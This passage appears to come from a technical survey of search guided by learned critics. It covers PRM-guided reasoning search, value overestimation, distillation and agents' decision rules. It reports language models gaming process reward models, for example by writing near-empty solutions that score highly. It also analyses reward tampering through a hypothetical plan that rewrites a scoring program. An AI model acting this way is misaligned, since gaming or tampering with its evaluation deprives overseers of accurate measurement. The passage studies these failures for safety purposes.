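| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7 | 82 |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9 | 210 |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8 | 202 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2 | 187 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |
| Majority vote among 8, no PRM | 71.4 | 82 |
| At least one of 8 correct | 79.8 | 82 |

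Best-of-8 performed best, with a small but statistically significant lead over greedy search. Its lead over beam search and Monte Carlo tree search was not statistically significant, but beam search generated about 2.5 times as much text as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search about 11 times as much.

The average for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one set, the science and engineering questions from the MMLU benchmark, where it scored 31.7 per cent against 74.0 for best-of-8. Over the other 22 sets it averaged 73.0 per cent and best-of-8 averaged 72.6. Each method beat the other on ten of those sets, and they tied on two. Monte Carlo tree search, which ignores the PRM's scores for partial solutions, was thus about level with best-of-8 outside MMLU, but it used far more computation.

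Greedy best-first search failed mostly because it did not finish. It reached a complete solution in only 52.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 98 per cent for most of the other methods, probably because it compares the scores of partial solutions of different lengths. A two-step solution has had fewer chances to go wrong than a ten-step one, so its score tends to be higher, and the search keeps returning to early steps. A variant that gives extra weight to longer solutions reached only 48.1 per cent.

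Cinquin and colleagues also checked whether greedy search did badly for lack of candidates. They wrote an algorithm that treats each new sample as a cost c and keeps sampling next steps while

E[ max(0, f − m) ] > c

where m is the best score so far and f is the unknown score of the next sample. The algorithm estimates the distribution of f from the scores it has already seen. Its best version reached 71.4 per cent. Raising the number of candidates in plain greedy search from 6 to 20 did not help either. Better ways of finding high-scoring steps brought no gain, so the limit seems to lie in the scores.

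The last row of the table supports this. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 79.8 per cent of questions, but the PRM chose a correct answer for only 72.7 per cent. When a correct answer was available, the PRM missed it about one time in eleven. It beat a simple majority vote by just 1.3 percentage points.

Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the eventual answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM becomes less reliable the further a step is from the end. The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other datasets.

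Part of that decline would occur even with a perfect critic. Ten steps from the end, the outcome still depends on steps the model has not written, so no score can correlate perfectly with it. A PRM that correctly finds no error in the first half of a solution also looks wrong in this test if the model makes a mistake in the second half. The drop from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore overstates how much worse the early scores are, although it measures how little they help a search that must choose early.

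The study covers only one model paired with one critic, and better critics seem to support more search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several PRMs in beam search with four, eight or 12 samples for each retained solution. The advantage of a PRM trained on both step labels and final outcomes was clearest with more samples. With 12, it beat one trained on outcomes alone by 4.9 per cent on both problem sets. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which a model generates in place of human judgements, did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of samples.

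Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, also found gains from steering. They tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on sampled outcomes, a beam of four raised accuracy from 42.3 to 51.2 per cent for Mistral, from 59.2 to 65.4 for Llama and from 71.7 to 75.1 for Qwen. These gains are over a single sampled answer, whereas Cinquin and colleagues compared tree search with best-of-8. The findings are compatible, because PRM-guided search can beat a single answer even when choosing among eight finished answers does about as well with less compute.

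### Telling noise from exploitation

Accuracy can stay flat as search increases whether the critic is merely noisy or the search is exploiting its errors. If the value errors are unrelated to correctness, more search improves the answer slowly or hardly at all, and on average the chosen answer is never worse than a random pick. When the search exploits the errors, accuracy falls as it tries more candidates, and the winning answers tend to share some feature that the critic scores too highly.

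Most of Cinquin and colleagues' results look like noise. Accuracy in greedy search fell by 0.4 points when the number of candidates more than tripled, which is too little to indicate a trend. One result does look like exploitation, but it comes from how the researchers combined the step scores, not from the PRM itself. Accuracy dropped to 67.6 per cent when they ranked the eight answers by the sum of their step scores. Each step adds a positive number to the sum, so this rule favours long solutions regardless of quality.

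Dalal and colleagues predict harm from noise alone. Their model has one correct candidate, whose true quality exceeds that of all the others by Δ, and the scorer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They derive a largest useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )

At Δ = 2.33σ, the formula gives 16. Beyond this point the best wrong candidate is expected to score higher than the right one, but the right one still wins far more often than chance. In the same model it has the highest score about 70 per cent of the time among 16 candidates and about 44 per cent among 100, compared with 6 and 1 per cent for a random pick. The formula therefore marks where the scores become misleading about the winner's quality, not where search becomes worse than no search.

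When they replaced the PRM with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the language model itself, widening the beam from one to four did lower accuracy, by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. If these drops are real, independent noise cannot explain them, which would suggest that perplexity favours fluent but faulty steps. But the evidence is thin. The averages come from three runs, and Llama's standard error was 1.3 points with one beam and 3.4 with four, so its drop is only about 1.5 times the combined standard error.

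*From r to Q* (2024) reports a clearer case in summarization. Its beam search used a language model already tuned against a reward model, with the language model's own probabilities as scores. Two beams improved the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, but with five or seven, quality declined and the summaries became much longer. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) attributes such failures to inflated values in situations that training rarely covered, which beam search then selects because it maximizes value.

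Ordinary tests of PRMs would miss the problem. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that they measure whether a PRM finds errors or ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones. Neither test shows how the PRM behaves when a program builds solutions to raise its score. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on PRM scores alone. The scores became nearly perfect while the model still solved almost none of the competition problems. Training against Qwen's PRM produced minimal text with too little substance to contain errors, which is a natural way to score well on a PRM that looks for the first error. This shows that the PRM Cinquin and colleagues used has exploitable errors, but not that their searches reached them, because training can move a model much further from its usual output than choosing among a few samples can.

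### Backtracking with an imperfect critic

Rohatgi and colleagues start from a different aim. Instead of finding the answer with the highest score, they want to draw answers with probability proportional to

(probability that the language model writes the answer) × (reward of the answer)

If the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this yields the language model's own answers with the wrong ones removed. A program that had the exact value of every partial answer could do this one step at a time, choosing each next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the value of the resulting text.

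Small errors in a learned critic can ruin this method over a long text. In one of their examples, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the critic is exact except that it overrates every string ending in a by 10 per cent. The sampler then writes a 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. This bias is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters. But a correct string of 10,000 letters normally contains about 5,000 a's, give or take 50, while the sampler produces about 5,240, so its output barely overlaps with the target.

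In another example, the critic lags by one step, so it gives a text the true value of that text without its last step. Every candidate for the next step then gets the same score, which doesn't help the sampler choose among them. But the score still shows whether the previous step was good, which is useful to a program that can backtrack.

Their algorithm, VGB, can go back. It walks through the tree of partial answers, and at each point it gives every possible move a weight:

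weight of removing the last step = V̂(current text)

weight of adding step a = P(a) · V̂(current text + a)

P(a) is the language model's probability for the step. VGB picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. (Half the time it stays where it is, a technical device that makes its long-run behaviour well defined.)

With an exact critic, the value of a text equals the average value of its continuations, so the weight of going back equals the total weight of the forward steps, and half of the walk's moves go back. If the critic instead scores the current text at 0.4 but its continuations average only 0.1, 80 per cent of the moves go back. The walk therefore tends to back out of an overrated text as soon as the critic gives its continuations a lower average score.

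In the long run, the walk moves from a text to its continuation as often as it moves back, whatever the critic's scores. How often it visits a finished answer therefore depends only on the language model's probability for that answer and the answer's own score. Errors in the scores of partial answers affect how long the walk takes but not which finished answers it visits most.

This guarantee requires an exact reward for finished answers and partial scores that are always within a factor of 1 + ε of their true values. For an answer of H steps, the number of moves in the walk grows roughly as H² · (1 + ε)⁴. The walk may also end on an unfinished text and need to be rerun, so the total grows as H³ unless the method is refined. At H = 100, the H² factor alone is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for writing the answer straight through.

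An exact final reward is realistic for code with complete tests, but not for a mathematics question whose answer nobody knows. If a learned model scores the finished answers, its scoring errors carry over to the output. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that requires the scores to be accurate on average over the correct answers. They also prove that average accuracy over the language model's ordinary text is not enough for any efficient algorithm. Training on sampled outcomes controls errors over ordinary text, so it does not by itself ensure the guarantee holds.

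The experiments with VGB were small. On the letter task with a trained critic, VGB came closer to the target distribution than step-by-step sampling did, and its advantage grew with string length. It also balanced accuracy and variety well when completing strings of brackets, and produced a more accurate distribution of lengths when a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. These gains mostly required extra computation.

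Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search can fail even when every value is exact. Suppose one opening always leads to an answer worth 0.6, while another leads to an answer worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Their expected values are 0.6 and 0.5, so a search that keeps only the higher-valued opening never finds the answer worth 1. If each value were instead the best reachable outcome, the second opening would score 1 and the search would keep it.

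### Agents choosing among candidate actions

The best contrary evidence comes from language models that act as agents, running commands or calling tools over many steps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary language model as the critic, with no extra training. The model reads two candidates and rates each on a 20-point scale. The program averages the 20 possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, which avoids the ties that single ratings produce.

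In one experiment, the agent sampled several candidate actions at every step and the critic chose one. On TauBench, a benchmark of tool-using agents, success rose from 48.7 per cent with one candidate to 54.0 with three and 55.7 with nine. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents working at a command line, the corresponding rates were 49.8, 51.4 and 54.3 per cent. These gains are evidence against a general claim that critics cannot judge unfinished work.

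But nine candidates is too few to reveal exploitation. Suppose the critic badly overrates one action in 1,000. With nine candidates per step, such an action would appear at fewer than 1 per cent of steps, or in about 24 per cent of 30-step tasks. With 100 candidates, it would appear in about 95 per cent of those tasks. Results would therefore improve between one and nine candidates whether the critic had this flaw or only random noise. In Yu and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, the reward model also improved results at small N on some benchmarks before worsening them at 512. A test for exploitation would need dozens or hundreds of candidates per step and a check on whether the chosen actions look increasingly odd.

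On TauBench the gain was already slowing, with 5.3 of the 7.0 points arriving by the third candidate.

Kwok and colleagues found larger gains from choosing among finished runs. On the 89 tasks in the second version of Terminal-Bench, a single run succeeded 52.6 per cent of the time, and choosing among 20 runs per task by comparing every pair raised this to 67.4 per cent. The step-by-step test used different agents, so the gains are not directly comparable, but the pattern resembles the one in mathematics. A stronger agent, GPT-5.5, improved from 83.1 to 86.5 per cent with five runs per task, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1 per cent.

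Some of the remaining gap comes from errors that repeated rating cannot remove. Averaging 16 ratings instead of using one raised the critic's accuracy on pairs of runs from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent, with diminishing returns. Kwok and colleagues explain that averaging reduces the variance of the ratings but leaves their bias unchanged. A search over many candidates will find actions that the critic's bias favours, however many ratings are averaged.

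Their measurements of partial runs also suggest what that bias may be. They scored runs at successive points and computed the rank correlation between a point's position in the run and its score, which was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones. Since the score also rose steadily in most failed runs, it largely reflects how much work the agent has done. An agent that compared unfinished runs by this score would often prefer the one that had gone furthest, even if it was heading for failure.

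## What happens when search results become training data

AlphaZero, KataGo and MuZero train their networks on the games they play using search, so an error in the critic can affect the next version of the critic as well as the next move. Whether training removes or strengthens such errors depends mostly on what the critic learns to predict.

### One turn of the loop

An AlphaZero-style program plays a game against itself, searching before every move. It then trains the policy network to predict, for each position, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. It trains the critic on a *target*, a number used in place of the position's true value. The next game uses the updated networks. If training goes well, the search has a better prior and better leaf scores, and its moves become better examples for the next round.

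In this kind of copying, which researchers call *distillation*, a network learns to produce in one step roughly what a search needed hundreds of simulations to find. The result depends on what the network copies. Visit counts summarize a long search well, because most visits go to moves with high scores. In a short search, many visits may go to bad moves because every simulation has to try some move. In *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) built a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each, and varied how many of the actions ended the episode. When most actions were fatal and searches were short, an agent that copied visit counts had trouble retaining which actions were safe. With longer searches, it learned the task reliably.

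Training a policy only on successful plans can also make later searches less successful. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a robotics study, later searches succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time with a policy trained on every feasible step in the search trees. With a policy trained only on the steps of successful plans, they succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time, because those plans left out other useful partial plans.

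### Three targets for the critic

AlphaZero and KataGo train the critic on the final result of the game. This target contains no estimates, so the critic's past errors can affect it only through the moves the program chose. The target is noisy, however, because one late blunder causes every earlier position in the game to be labeled a loss, including positions that were winning.

MuZero does the same in board games, but its Atari targets combine n observed rewards with a value estimated by search.

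Q-learning, an older method that needs no search, relies on estimates more heavily. It learns a score Q̂(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and its target is

r + γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent received and s′ is the state that followed. After a single real reward, the rest of the target is the critic's own highest estimate.

Overrating can build up under this rule. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. Each state has four actions, and each time the critic trains, its score for every action is off by a new random amount between −0.1 and +0.1. The highest of four such errors averages +0.06. With γ = 0.99, the first round of targets averages 0.99 × 0.06 = 0.059. The critic learns these targets and adds new errors, so the second round averages 0.99 × (0.059 + 0.06) = 0.118. The average target reaches 3.8 after 100 rounds and levels off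 at 5.9, about 60 times the largest error the critic can add in one round.

Playing the episode to its end in the real environment exposes the mistake, because the rewards add up to zero every time. A critic trained on that total therefore has no inflated targets to learn from. The next table repeats the calculation for the three kinds of target, with the same upward error of 0.06 per round.

| Target | Weight on the critic's estimate | Average overrating in the long run |
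|---|---|---|
| Final result | 0 | 0 |
| Ten real rewards, then an estimate | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| One real reward, then an estimate | 0.99 | 5.9 |

The middle row probably overstates the problem for MuZero, because its search averages leaf scores, which produces a smaller upward bias than taking their maximum.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this drift in Q-learning in 1993. For m equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, each round's target is too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), which gives the 0.059 above. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning, which uses one critic to choose the action and a second to score it. If their errors are independent, the second critic's error on the chosen action averages zero and the drift in the example disappears. The method can underrate states instead, because the action chosen with the first critic is sometimes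 not the best.

### Errors that the agent's own play misses

A critic can also badly overrate one particular action. Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which is worth 0.5 and has a score of 0.5, and action B, which is worth 0 and has a score of 0.9. An agent that takes the action with the highest score tries B and receives nothing. If training moves the score halfway towards the outcome, B's score drops to 0.45, and the agent takes A from then on. Training corrects the error because the high score made the agent try B. Underrated actions aren't corrected this way because the agent avoids them, which is one reason agents also try actions at random.

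Suppose the agent learns from a fixed set of records in which somebody else always took A. The records don't show what happens after B, so they can't correct its score of 0.9. If the critic trains on its own highest estimate, that 0.9 also enters the targets for every earlier state from which the agent can reach this choice, and further training on the same records spreads the error. This is the central difficulty of *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains agents on existing data without letting them act.

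An agent that searches while collecting its own data can have the same problem. If the search looks ahead from B and finds that it leads to no reward, the agent takes A. That is the right choice, but the agent's data then has no example of B leading to no reward, so the critic keeps scoring B at 0.9.

The effect can be large in robot control. TD-MPC2 is an agent that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and scores the end of each plan with its critic. In agents of this family, the critic trains on the planner's recorded experience, a network policy trains on the critic, and that policy then proposes actions to the planner (*Beyond Policy Alignment*, 2026). *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's estimate of the network policy with the rewards the policy earned over 100 episodes. The critic overrated the policy by 15 per cent on a simple task with 4 control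 dimensions, and by 231, 746 and 2,159 per cent on three tasks with 36 to 61 dimensions. The planner's records contained too few of the actions that the network policy tended to choose, so the critic's errors about those actions went uncorrected.

Lin and colleagues changed how the network policy was trained to keep it close to the planner's actions, so that the targets would rarely depend on the critic's score for an action outside the records. Overrating fell on all four tasks, and the average score on a suite of simulated humanoid tasks more than doubled.

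*Dream-MPC* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It tested TD-MPC2's critic on episodes from a much stronger agent. A critic trained without planning gave every episode about the same value, which was far too low, while one trained with planning made much smaller errors. The planner tries many random action sequences, which can lead the agent to good actions that its own policy would have missed. The two studies tested the critic on different actions, so both can be right. Planning can give the critic evidence about good actions but leave it without evidence about bad ones that the network policy still favours.

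Search with Amortized Value Estimates (SAVE), a method from Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, recovers some of the lost evidence. A search that rejects B has already computed a low value for it, but most agents discard that value. SAVE stores the searched values of all the actions at each state the agent visits, including the ones it did not take. It then trains the critic with both an ordinary Q-learning loss on real experience and a loss that pulls the critic's relative scores towards the searched ones.

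Hamrick and colleagues tested SAVE on tasks in which an agent stacks blocks to reach a target or cover obstacles, with 10 simulations per action during training. Without the second loss, performance collapsed when they switched off the search at test time, which suggests that the critic's scores were poor. Searching more than in training could also make this agent worse, because the search used the same poor scores at its leaves. With the second loss, the agent earned more reward on all three tasks. But SAVE had an exact simulator in all these experiments. With a learned model, the values from search can also be wrong, and the researchers suggest giving them less weight where the model is unreliable.

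Training on actual game results can also leave value errors in positions that self-play rarely reaches. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to have found and removed the exploits that are easy to discover, but KataGo's own games rarely contained the encircled groups that it misjudges.

### Language models trained on checked answers

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, distinguishes searches that improve a single answer at test time from searches whose results train the language model. The second kind uses the same loop as AlphaZero, and the question of which targets to train on comes up again.

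*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers and used no learned critic. A program checks each finished solution and gives it +1 if the answer is right and −1 otherwise. In a solution of l steps, step i receives the fraction i/l of this result, with a minimum of 0.1, so the last steps get the most credit or blame. If a step has already led to a right answer, later failures do not lower its value. This resembles a maximum backup, but the score it keeps comes from a checked answer. The method can still reward a faulty step if the solution happens to end in the right number.

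When a round of search finds no right answer, the method trains the model away from the wrong solution the model was most confident in. This worked better than using a random wrong solution or the one the model was least confident in.

The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already trained for 3,000 steps on checked answers. It averaged 61.70 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. Fifty more training steps with tree search took 330 GPU-hours and raised the average to 62.95 per cent. Ordinary training reached 61.78 per cent with about the same compute and 62.02 per cent with nearly six times as much. The model answered the benchmark questions without tree search, so the policy itself had improved.

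The gain is small, and Wu and colleagues needed five changes to their first version to reach it. That version scored 60.27 per cent, below the starting model. They reported every version's scores on the same six benchmarks. If they also used those scores to choose among the versions, the optimizer's curse applies to their result too.

Simpler self-training with an exact checker can produce larger gains. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, used a small model that refines a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it word by word. In each round, the model attempted 50,000 problems, a program kept the correct answers, and the model trained on them. After five rounds on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, accuracy rose from 79.8 to 99.1 per cent with the full 64 refinement steps, and from 68.8 to 93.8 per cent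 with only 16. On an arithmetic puzzle, four rounds raised the 16-step accuracy from 24.3 to 45.6 per cent but barely changed the 64-step accuracy, so training there mainly taught the model to do in fewer steps what it could already do in 64.

### Language models trained on a critic's scores

When nobody knows the right answers, a PRM can select the solutions to train on. The effect of selection then compounds over rounds. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the results of best-of-8 exactly. The next round of best-of-8 chooses among eight answers that are each already the best of eight, which is the same as best-of-64 from the original model. Four rounds amount to best-of-4,096, and five to best-of-32,768. If the PRM gives its highest scores to a kind of bad answer that the original model writes once in 10,000 attempts, such answers make up 0.08 per cent of the output after one round, 34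 per cent after four and 96 per cent after five.

Real models copy imperfectly, and a bad answer that never appears among a round's samples cannot spread. But the calculation shows why a PRM that chooses well among eight answers may be unsafe to train on repeatedly. When a program checks the answers, the same compounding favours correct ones.

The clearest experiments from 2026 use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model directly to raise its score, rather than self-training on selected solutions. The small model trained by Tiwari and colleagues earned nearly perfect PRM scores while solving almost none of its competition problems. On new problems, its average score from Skywork's PRM rose from 0.25 before training to 0.64 after. When another language model reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.47, so about 43 per cent of the gain came from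 style. The other 57 per cent remained after rewording, but it did not come with correct answers.

With Qwen's PRM, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps. By then the model answered every problem with only a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. These competition problems are very hard for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

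*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that learned to write critiques and received a process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the process reward kept rising while the reward for correct outcomes fell, because the model was repeating the same critique.

Han, Hu and Liu isolated the effect of keeping a critic up to date. Before the self-training described above, they trained their model to raise the score of a critic that predicts, from a partly refined answer, whether the finished answer will pass the check. The model started at 44.0 per cent accuracy on Game24. When the researchers retrained the critic's output layers after every update on fresh, checked answers from the current model, accuracy ended at 57.5 per cent. When they left the critic unchanged, accuracy rose to 49.3 per cent and then fell to 0.5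 per cent, while the critic's predicted chance of success approached certainty.

Both runs began with the same critic, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the outcomes. The answer it ranked highest was correct 94 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for a random pick. These figures were for answers from the original model, and training moved the model away from those answers. Retraining the critic on checked answers works like the visit to action B in the earlier example, because each new kind of overrated answer soon appears in the critic's data with its real result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a related method, PRIME, which derives rewards for single steps from checked outcomes and the policy's own answers.

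### A policy without its critic

After distillation, the policy can act without search. KataGo's policy network alone plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Other systems still depend heavily on search. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that much of TD-MPC2's performance on difficult movement tasks comes from planning when it acts, and that its network policy performs much worse than the planner.

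A searching agent and a distilled policy may choose the same action for different reasons. Replacing the critic would immediately change the searching agent's choices, because the agent compares scores as it acts, but it would not affect the distilled policy, which acts without a critic. The distilled policy produces the actions that its training reinforced, including any that the critic overrated. Tiwari and colleagues' model can write its empty opening sentence without a PRM, and its behaviour does not show that it is trying to raise a score, since a habit that the critic favoured is enough to explain it.

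This does not rule out that a distilled policy optimizes for the score. A large network might learn to estimate the score internally and use that estimate to choose actions, and in familiar situations its behaviour could look just like habit. The difference would show in unfamiliar situations, where a policy optimizing for the score would look for new ways to raise it.

Programs such as KataGo start their search from a prior distilled from earlier searches, so errors in the critic can affect both the prior and the leaf scores. If the developers fixed the critic, the leaf scores would improve at once, but the prior would still send the first simulations towards moves the old critic had favoured until further training changed the prior.

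## Does the search pursue the critic's score or the outcomes it forecasts?

A program that searches against a critic picks the plan with the highest score, but "the score" could mean either the value the current critic gives to the situation the plan should lead to or the value a scoring program will report after the agent has acted. The designers built the critic to forecast an outcome, and they want neither score for its own sake. Both scores and the outcome usually favour the same plan, but they can favour different plans when the critic is wrong or when a plan can interfere with the scoring.

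### Three decision rules

Suppose a company uses a searching agent to choose a plan for keeping its customers. For each plan p, a model forecasts S_p, the state of the business one month after the plan starts. A critic then estimates from that state what share of the customers will remain after a year. When the year is over, a scoring program reads the customer records and reports a share. Call this reading M_p, and call the share of customers who really stayed Y_p. The agent could choose by any of these rules:

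- *current-critic rule*: take the plan with the highest E[ V̂_now(S_p) ]
- *future-score rule*: take the plan with the highest E[ M_p ]
- *outcome rule*: take the plan with the highest E[ Y_p | K ]

V̂_now is the current critic. K is everything the agent knows, including the critic's scores and how the critic came to give them. Critic-score maximization, as defined earlier, covers both the current-critic rule and the future-score rule, which can lead the agent to act differently.

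Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same difference for reward functions. Their subject is *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Let Θ_i be the reward function in force at step i, t the present step and m the last one. A standard reinforcement-learning agent, in their analysis, picks the policy with the highest expected value of

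R(S_{t+1}; Θ_{t+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

Each future state counts for whatever the function in force at that time will give it, so the agent may gain by changing the function. The remedy they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 2007 uses the present function throughout:

R(S_{t+1}; Θ_t) + … + R(S_m; Θ_t)

Daniel Dewey had made a similar distinction in *Learning What to Value* (2011). A reward maximizer acts to increase the rewards it will receive, so it may manipulate whoever hands them out. An observation-utility maximizer judges possible futures with the utility function it has now, so changing that function does not make any of those futures better by its present standard. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), the difference is which utility function the agent uses to judge what happens next. A "hedonistic" agent uses the one it will have by then,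 u_{t+1}, while the other two types in the paper use the present one, u_t.

The outcome rule is close to what Dewey called a value learner. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates a value learner with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The right destination depends on whether the customer is at home or at work, so the drone assigns probabilities to several candidate utility functions and updates the probabilities when it learns where the customer is.

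### Which plan each rule takes

Plan A fixes the billing errors that drive customers away. It would keep 62 per cent of customers, and today's critic scores it 0.64. Plan B gives every customer a personal account manager. It would keep 40 per cent, but today's critic scores it 0.81 because customers with account managers had high retention in the company's records. The company had assigned account managers only to large clients, who rarely leave anyway. Plan C neglects the customers and rewrites the scoring program to report 0.99 whatever the records contain. It would keep 10 per cent, and today's critic scores it 0.15. Plans A and B leave the scoring program alone, so the score it later reports equals the share of customers who stayed.

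| Rule, and the number it compares | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-critic: today's score | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.15 | B |
| Future-score: reading after a year | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.99 | C |
| Outcome: expected retention, taking today's scores at face value | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.15 | B |
| Outcome: expected retention, after learning why B scores well | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.15 | A |

The last two rows differ because the agent has learned that only large clients were given account managers. The records therefore give no evidence that a manager keeps anyone from leaving, so the agent bases its estimate on the 40 per cent of all customers who stay in an ordinary year. Under the outcome rule, the agent had treated the critic's score of 0.81 as evidence about retention. Now that it knows how managers were assigned, it gives that score much less weight and switches to plan A.

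The explanation does not change the choice under the current-critic rule. The forecast state under plan B still contains the account managers, and V̂_now is a fixed function of that state, so its output is still 0.81. The explanation could affect the choice only if somebody retrained the critic or if the critic took such explanations as an input. It does not change the choice under the future-score rule either, because plan C still has the highest expected reading.

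The outcome rule also gives the agent a reason to investigate. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that account managers work, in which case B would keep 81 per cent of customers, and a 40 per cent chance that they do not, in which case B would keep 40 per cent. B's expected retention is then about 65 per cent, barely above A's 64 per cent. If a small trial could settle the question first, the agent would choose B when managers work and A when they do not, raising expected retention to 74 per cent, a gain of almost 10 percentage points. An agent that follows the current-critic rule would place no value on the trial, since B scores 0.81 before and after it.

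### When the evidence itself can be corrupted

Plan C doesn't tempt an agent that applies the outcome rule correctly. Suppose an honest scoring program gives a high reading 95 per cent of the time when retention is good and 5 per cent of the time when it is bad. If good and bad are equally likely beforehand, a high reading raises the chance of good retention to 95 per cent. Plan C alters the program so that the reading is high in both cases, and an agent that knows this will still put the chance at 50 per cent after a high reading.

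But the agent has to know how readings arise, and it cannot learn this from the readings alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent never observes the intended reward, so the designer must specify how the data relate to it. If the specification wrongly treats every reading as reliable, the agent will predict that plan C leads to strong evidence of good retention. A value learner evaluates each future using the beliefs it would hold there, so it will choose plan C, as an agent following the future-score rule would. If the specification instead treats a reliable correction as unreliable, the agent will ignore the correction.

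Everitt and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, an agent that learns the intended reward in this way has no reason to influence the data from its user except to make it more informative. They don't consider even this incentive entirely safe, because the agent might interrogate the user forcefully to learn more.

### Plain search follows the current-critic rule

Tree search, beam search and best-of-N all compare scores from a critic that stays fixed while the search runs. In the retention example, the computation has no variable for the critic's reading a year from now. Plan C's reading of 0.99 would raise its rank only if it raised V̂_now(S_C), which it does not. Plan B wins because the critic overrates the state it leads to. The search exploits the critic's errors without seeking a high reading. Alex Turner's argument, covered in the next section, depends on whether this still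 counts as aiming at the evaluator.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *clarifying wireheading terminology* makes nearly the same claim about reinforcement learning in general. (*Wireheading* means obtaining reward by acting on the reward mechanism directly.) The commenter could not recall any algorithm in which the agent estimates how its actions would change its own code and then judges the results with the changed code. They added that this does not guarantee good behaviour, because the current value function may give a high value to states in which the agent has tampered with the source of its reward. If today's critic had scored plan C at 0.90, for example, the current-critic rule would have chosen it.

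The current-critic rule can also fail because of the critic's inputs. Suppose plan C falsifies the customer records instead of rewriting the scoring program, and the agent's model forecasts what the company's dashboard will show, not what the customers will do. The forecast dashboard looks excellent under plan C, so today's critic gives it a high score and the rule picks that plan. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the reward function's input, and using the present reward function does not solve it. One remedy they discuss comes from Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which proposed basing rewards on the agent's own model of the underlying situation. In the example, the critic would score the forecast of what the customers will do. This works only if the model represents the customers and the critic interprets the model's internal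 description correctly.

### MuZero's forecasts

MuZero is a hard case for the claim. It ranks forecast states with the current critic, as the current-critic rule requires, but in Schrittwieser et al.'s design those states need to hold only what helps predict rewards, values and policies. Ranking them therefore comes close to ranking predicted rewards. He et al. cite a study that found MuZero's learned dynamics can diverge considerably from the real ones.

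If MuZero ran the company, it would learn to predict the reading as its reward, since that is the number in its training records. As long as nobody has altered the scoring program, every high reading in the records comes from a year in which customers stayed. MuZero would then have no example of plan C, and might well give it a low value because the plan resembles other months in which the company neglected its customers. Once the records include a few altered programs, accurate prediction gives plan C a value near 0.99. This value is correct by the formal definition of the value function, since the reading is the reward, but as a forecast of retention it is too high by almost 0.9.

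Training MuZero on readings thus moves its choice towards that of the future-score rule, but only through experience or generalization from it. An agent that followed the future-score rule and understood the scoring program well would take plan C the first time it became available. This issue does not arise in Go, because no move can change how the rules count the result. The remaining errors in Go, such as KataGo's misjudged rings, are like plan B.

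A planner's ordinary performance cannot show whether it computes rewards from forecast observations with a known formula or uses rewards predicted directly by its learned model. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) compared the two methods on a pole-balancing task and found that planning with predicted rewards did only marginally worse. Nobody can tamper with the reward in this task, so the two rewards differ only by prediction error. The paper also notes that computing rewards from images is usually impossible or infeasible, so a planner that works from images usually has to use predicted rewards. This method is easier to build, but tampered rewards in the training data can mislead the planner.

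### An agent that judges its own updates

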